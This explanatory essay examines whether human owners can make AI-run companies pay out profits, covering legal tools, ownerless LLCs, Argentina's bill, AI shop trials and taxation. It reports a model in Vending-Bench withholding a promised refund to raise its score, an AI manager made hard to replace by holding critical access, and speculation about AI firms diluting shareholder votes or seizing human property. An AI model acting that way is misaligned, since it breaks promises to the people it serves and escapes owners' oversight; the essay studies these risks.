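Managers have less freedom to pursue growth at the owners' expense when takeovers are cheaper, and AI might lower the cost of a takeover. A bidder's AI system could estimate what the company would be worth if it paid out more, and after the purchase the new owner might only have to change the AI manager's instructions. But the AI manager could also spot a bidder early and propose defences to the board. And if one person holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, no bidder can succeed without that person's consent.

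Shareholders can also act for themselves. Oxford Law Blogs' *Artificial Persons in the AI Age* (2024) attributes their ultimate control to their constitutional rights in the company and their collective right to liquidate it and withdraw their capital. One shareholder can't use the collective right alone. Most shareholders don't try to supervise the company, which is reasonable according to *reining in big tech corporations* (2026) because the law obliges directors and managers to act for them. In an AI-run firm, shareholders would rely on directors who might understand little of what the firm does.

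An AI-run firm's speed is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a payout is much easier to check than an investment. Shareholders can't review a million decisions made between annual meetings, but they can see whether $5 million reached their accounts by the end of June. The greater danger is that the firm uses its speed to weaken the shareholders before they vote.

Suppose four AI-run companies each buy 20 percent of each of the other three. Companies then hold 60 percent of the votes in each one, and people hold 40 percent. People still have a claim on all the profits. If each company earns $10 from its own business and all four pay out everything they receive, each pays $25 in dividends, of which $15 goes to the other companies and $10 to people. But people no longer have enough votes to make any of the companies pay. Delaware law stops a company from voting its own shares through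 a subsidiary it controls, but owning 20 percent of a company doesn't usually make it a subsidiary. Japanese companies used holdings like these for decades to protect their managers.

### Courts

American courts rarely order a dividend if directors can give a business reason for keeping the money, and an AI manager could write a persuasive one every year. But a shareholder's lawyer can ask for any written instructions the AI was given. Henry Ford lost a dividend suit partly because of what he had said in public, and an instruction to expand the company whatever its owners received would be similar evidence. A shareholder would find it much harder to prove anything if the AI's objective came from training and nobody could read it, as in Critch's story.

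A contract gives owners a stronger case, because a judge enforcing a bond payment needs to know only the date and the amount due. The court still needs someone to punish or something to seize. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that prison doesn't frighten an AI system, according to tportal's *Tvrtke bez direktora, zaposlenika i vlasnika?* This matters less for a debt than for a crime, since a court can take money from the firm's bank account whoever manages the firm.

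### Instructing and replacing the AI manager

An AI system has no salary or career, so it lacks the motives for growth that Baumol, Galbraith and Jensen saw in human managers, though training may have given it a preference for growth.

Owners can also give an AI-run firm a payout rule. A program could send shareholders their money before the AI manager can spend it. This would achieve much of what Jensen wanted from debt, without the risk of bankruptcy. If the board can delete the rule without shareholder approval, it is no better than an ordinary dividend policy. If the rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, Delaware law generally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a change.

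The threat to dismiss an AI manager is credible only if the firm can run without it. If one system operates the factories and holds the passwords, and no one else understands the contracts, removing it might cost more than the missing dividends. The board could keep a second system ready to take over, but this would cost money every year and look like waste until the owners needed it.

### Three instructions for the same firm

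A hypothetical firm has $100 of assets, and its owners require a 10 percent annual return. For ten years its assets, including any it buys with reinvested profits, earn 20 percent a year. After that they earn 6 percent, but the firm can sell them for what they cost. How much the owners receive depends on how they word the AI manager's instructions.

| Instruction | Paid over ten years | Assets after ten years | What it does next | Value to owners today |
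|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the share price | $0 | $619 | may keep everything | depends on what buyers expect |
| Maximize the present value of payouts | $0 | $619 | sells the assets and pays $619 | $239 |
| Pay a quarter of profit | $102 | $405 | pays a quarter of a smaller profit | $99 |

If buyers always predicted payouts correctly, the share price would equal the present value of those payouts, and the top two instructions would be nearly equivalent. But a share's price falls when the company pays a dividend, so an AI system that measures only the price will count every dividend as a loss. Owners can fix that by telling it to count payouts too.

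Owners can't as easily remove the AI manager's stake in what share buyers believe. If investors pay $1.25 for each dollar in the business, as in Buffett's example, the manager gains by keeping a dollar even if that dollar earns only 6 percent. A year later it supports $1.325 of share value, which is worth about $1.20 today, more than the $1 that could have been paid out. The manager may also find it easier to make buyers optimistic than to find good projects.

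The AI manager that maximizes the present value of payouts does best in this example. It keeps everything while returns are high and pays owners when returns fall. But if the 20 percent returns never end, it never pays, partly because the discount rate is fixed at 10 percent. If AI made 20 percent returns available everywhere, owners could earn as much on money paid out to them and would gain nothing by waiting. A board that set the rate in a slower economy and never updated it could end up with a firm that kept everything.

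The manager with the fixed share pays $5 in the first year and 15 percent more each year after. If the high returns lasted, it would pay about $5.1 million in year 100, when the others might still have paid nothing. But it keeps investing three-quarters of its profit even when projects earn 6 percent, so after ten years the firm has $405 of assets but its shares are worth only about $110. If the owners then changed the rule and withdrew all the assets, the plan would be worth $212 today instead of $99.

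That is still $27 less than the best plan, but the early payments provide some insurance. Suppose the firm might refuse to pay in year ten, in which case the owners would lose everything left inside it. By then, owners with the fixed share have received payments worth $56 in today's money. They are better off than owners who waited if the chance of refusal is above about one in three.

The fixed share has a loophole too. An AI manager that wanted the firm to grow could spend heavily on research, which would lower reported profit and therefore the amount owed to shareholders. A payout rule based on assets, like the one for American foundations, would close this loophole.

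### Companies with no human owners

All these methods assume that people own the shares. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells a 1986 story by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen about a company that ends up with no owners. The founders set up a corporation to make widgets. It grows, sells shares to the public and passes to professional managers. Then it buys back all its shares, dismisses its employees and puts computers in charge. Dan-Cohen argued that its legal position would hardly change. It could still enforce its contracts and own property, and in the story it goes on donating to charities and supporting political candidates.

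A company cannot easily buy out all its owners. If it buys its shares a few at a time at a fair price, each remaining share represents more of the company, and whoever holds the last one owns all of it. Buying that share at a fair price would take the company's entire value. The company can keep its factories only if it borrows the money or buys shares for less than they are worth.

Suppose a company worth $100 earns $10 a year and borrows the full $100 at 6 percent, though few lenders would lend it that much. It can use the loan to buy out its owners, then repay the debt from its earnings in about sixteen years. The owners receive $100, so the buyout is a payout, but it happens only once. After the debt is repaid, no person has a claim to the $10 a year.

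A company might also be able to buy its own shares cheaply by keeping payouts low. The earlier company, which banked $4 of its $10 every year, had shares worth only $60. If the banked money earns 10 percent, it reaches about $64 in ten years, enough to buy all the shares. The plan would probably fail if shareholders expected it. Anyone who refused to sell would own a larger part of the company as others sold, so the price should rise as soon as the buying began.

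The law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed a route that doesn't require buying anyone out. It uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American business form that runs largely on an agreement among its members, who are its owners. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, argued that such an agreement can give legal effect to whatever an algorithm does. Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, set out the steps:

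1. One person creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular piece of software determines.
3. She transfers the software's equipment to the LLC.
4. She withdraws and leaves the LLC with no members.

*In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021) points out that the software doesn't have to be clever. A cloud storage service that collects fees and rents disk space would be enough.

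Whether courts would accept the last step is less certain. Bayern and his co-authors acknowledge that state laws often don't allow or anticipate a company of this kind. New York lets an LLC go without members for 180 days, or for another period set in its agreement. Legal scholars agree much more widely that software can run a company that still has owners. LoPucki, in *Algorithmic entities*, describes a consensus among them that anyone with the means can legally put an algorithm in control of a company.

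Other countries' laws make an ownerless company harder to create:

- In Germany, a limited company can lose its only member, for instance by inheriting his shares. Most scholars think it may then exist only until someone dissolves it. Its directors must be human.
- In Switzerland, a company can't own all its own shares, because it can't vote them and nobody could take part in the annual meeting. It also needs a human director.
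- A Swiss foundation has no members, but it needs human trustees, a permitted purpose and government supervision.
- A British company needs at least one human director. A limited liability partnership needs two members, but both can be companies.

In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a bill to create "non-human corporations". Some early reports, including tportal's, described companies that would not need human owners, directors or employees. In July, CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* found that the bill required a human administrator to oversee operations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that it also required a human promoter with unlimited liability. But researchers at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the original text would have let AI agents fill the board,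 according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial*. In August the government retreated, and its leader in the Senate promised changes that would require humans to be responsible for the companies.

That debate was about who would be responsible for a company's mistakes. A law can require a company to have a human administrator without giving anyone a right to its profits.

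People have little reason to create ownerless companies on a large scale, because the last member gives up a valuable business for nothing. A few might do it for a cause or to escape liability. Their companies would have no owners to pay and could reinvest whatever was left after costs and taxes.

### AI systems that have run shops

Trials of AI managers have so far involved very small businesses. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by giving them businesses to run, put a version of Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In this trial, called Project Vend, Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with suppliers, and it lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all its customers, and passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks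 that cost about $15.

Anthropic reported better results in December 2025, after it introduced newer models and a second AI system as chief executive. Weeks with negative margins had mostly stopped. But the AI chief executive approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused.

In a related trial at *The Wall Street Journal*, journalists gave the AI systems a forged document in which a supposed board suspended the chief executive's powers and stopped all profit-making sales. The systems accepted it and gave the goods away. An AI manager that accepts any plausible document would follow its owners' payout rule, but would also drop the rule if a thief sent it a convincing resolution. Better models may be harder to fool, but a firm would still need a secure way to establish who its owners are.

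Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and operates a vending machine business for a simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average in February 2026, compared with about $5,000 for its predecessor a few months earlier. Andon Labs had told Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximize its final bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, because every dollar counted towards its score. It would have much the same reason to withhold a dividend from shareholders.

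The score in this test is the bank balance, so a payment to owners would lower it. No published trial appears to have asked an AI manager to decide how much to pay its owners, or followed one long enough to see whether it kept a promise to pay later. A vending machine also soon runs out of good investments, so these trials don't cover the worrying case of a firm that keeps finding them. The AI systems tested are already out of date. Experts told CNA in July 2026 that AI agents still couldn't make fully autonomous business decisions, but that judgement could soon be out of date too.

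### Whether idle owners keep their claims

Even strong legal rights may lose their force before an owner uses them. People who expect this often compare human owners to Europe's landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and controlled most governments. They lost their dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries without a revolution. The new wealth came from factories and railways, which newcomers often built up from small beginnings. Landowners also struggled to claim much of the gain through higher rents, because they didn't know how much a factory could earn on their land.

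Even a small loss in each round of investment is enough to cause this. If newcomers capture 1 percent of all wealth in each round and keep what they have, the original owners hold 37 percent after a hundred rounds and less than 1 percent after about 460. If the newcomers are AI-run firms with no owners, the wealth they capture no longer belongs to people.

The comparison with aristocrats is also partly reassuring for shareholders. Many aristocrats' descendants are still rich, and they live better in most ways than their ancestors did. Their share of the economy shrank, but the economy was growing, so their incomes didn't have to fall. The industrialists who overtook them were also working for themselves, whereas AI managers that faithfully serve shareholders would be working for the existing owners. If every factory manager in 1800 had been devoted to enriching the landowners, the landowners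 would have kept a much larger share.

The harsher argument is that property depends on force. The Aztecs owned a lot of gold, but the Spanish had better weapons and took it. If AI systems become much more powerful than any government, shareholders' legal rights may not restrain them. The systems might respect one another's property because fighting each other would use up too many resources, and still take property that belongs to people.

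The biologist John Maynard Smith's work on animal conflict helps show when owners could make an AI-run firm pay. Suppose two equal rivals want something worth $10, and losing a fight costs $30. If they always fight, each loses $10 on average. If whoever arrives first keeps it, and each is first half the time, each gains $5 on average, so both do better by respecting ownership. But a rival that can win every fight at a cost of $1 gains $9 by attacking, so it has no selfish reason to follow the rule.

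People who expect property rights to hold reply that the law already protects owners who couldn't defend themselves, such as infants and elderly shareholders. Powerful companies accept this partly because the same courts and registers protect their own assets. If AI-run firms own shares alongside human pension funds, taking the pension funds' shares would make every other shareholder worry about losing theirs. AI systems that follow their instructions would also obey the law even without a selfish reason to.

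That argument is good while AI-run firms depend on human courts, but weak if they build their own. Owners would be safer if they collected some money every year. If the firm missed a payment in year three, they would find out while it was still small and governments could still act. An owner who first asks for money in year fifty won't find out until then whether the firm will pay her.

Owners can lose shares through inattention even under ordinary law. American states take custody of shares whose owners have been out of contact for a few years, and often sell them. One man who bought Amazon shares in the 1990s later found that Delaware had sold them for about $8,000 in 2008, before most of their rise in price. Amazon pays no dividend, so there were no missing cheques that might have alerted him.

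### Taxing AI-run firms

A government can collect money from a firm without the shareholders' help, but an ordinary profits tax may fail for the same reason dividends do. American firms can now deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they buy it. Suppose a firm earns $20 and spends all of it on robots. It has no taxable profit, and if it does the same every year, it never owes profits tax. In effect the government owns part of the firm's free cash flow, so, like the shareholders, it gets nothing while the firm reinvests everything it earns.

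In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that if AI replaces most human labour, governments could rely more on taxing what people consume. That would stop working well if autonomous AI systems produced most of the economy's output and used a growing share of it themselves, because human consumption would become a small part of the total. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock, and find that the best tax rate depends on how much people discount the future.

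Suppose AI-run firms have $100 of assets that earn 20 percent a year, and they reinvest whatever the government doesn't take. A tax of 10 percent of assets raises $10 in the first year, and the assets grow by 10 percent. A tax of 3 percent raises only $3, but the assets grow by 17 percent, and after about twenty years the lower tax raises more each year. Under the standard assumption about tastes used earlier for patient households, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount future enjoyment. People who discount it by 3 percent a year should take 3 percent of the assets each year. If they hardly discounted it, they would take almost nothing, and the tax authority could justify delaying payouts on the same grounds as the firm.

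A tax on assets requires valuing them, and an AI-run firm could dispute the value of its software for years. Computing power is easier to measure, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. Korinek and Lockwood also assess taxes on robots and computing, and public wealth funds. A fund that owned shares in AI-run firms would give citizens a claim on the profits, but it would have to get the firms to pay dividends, which the Chinese state for years did not do with its own companies.
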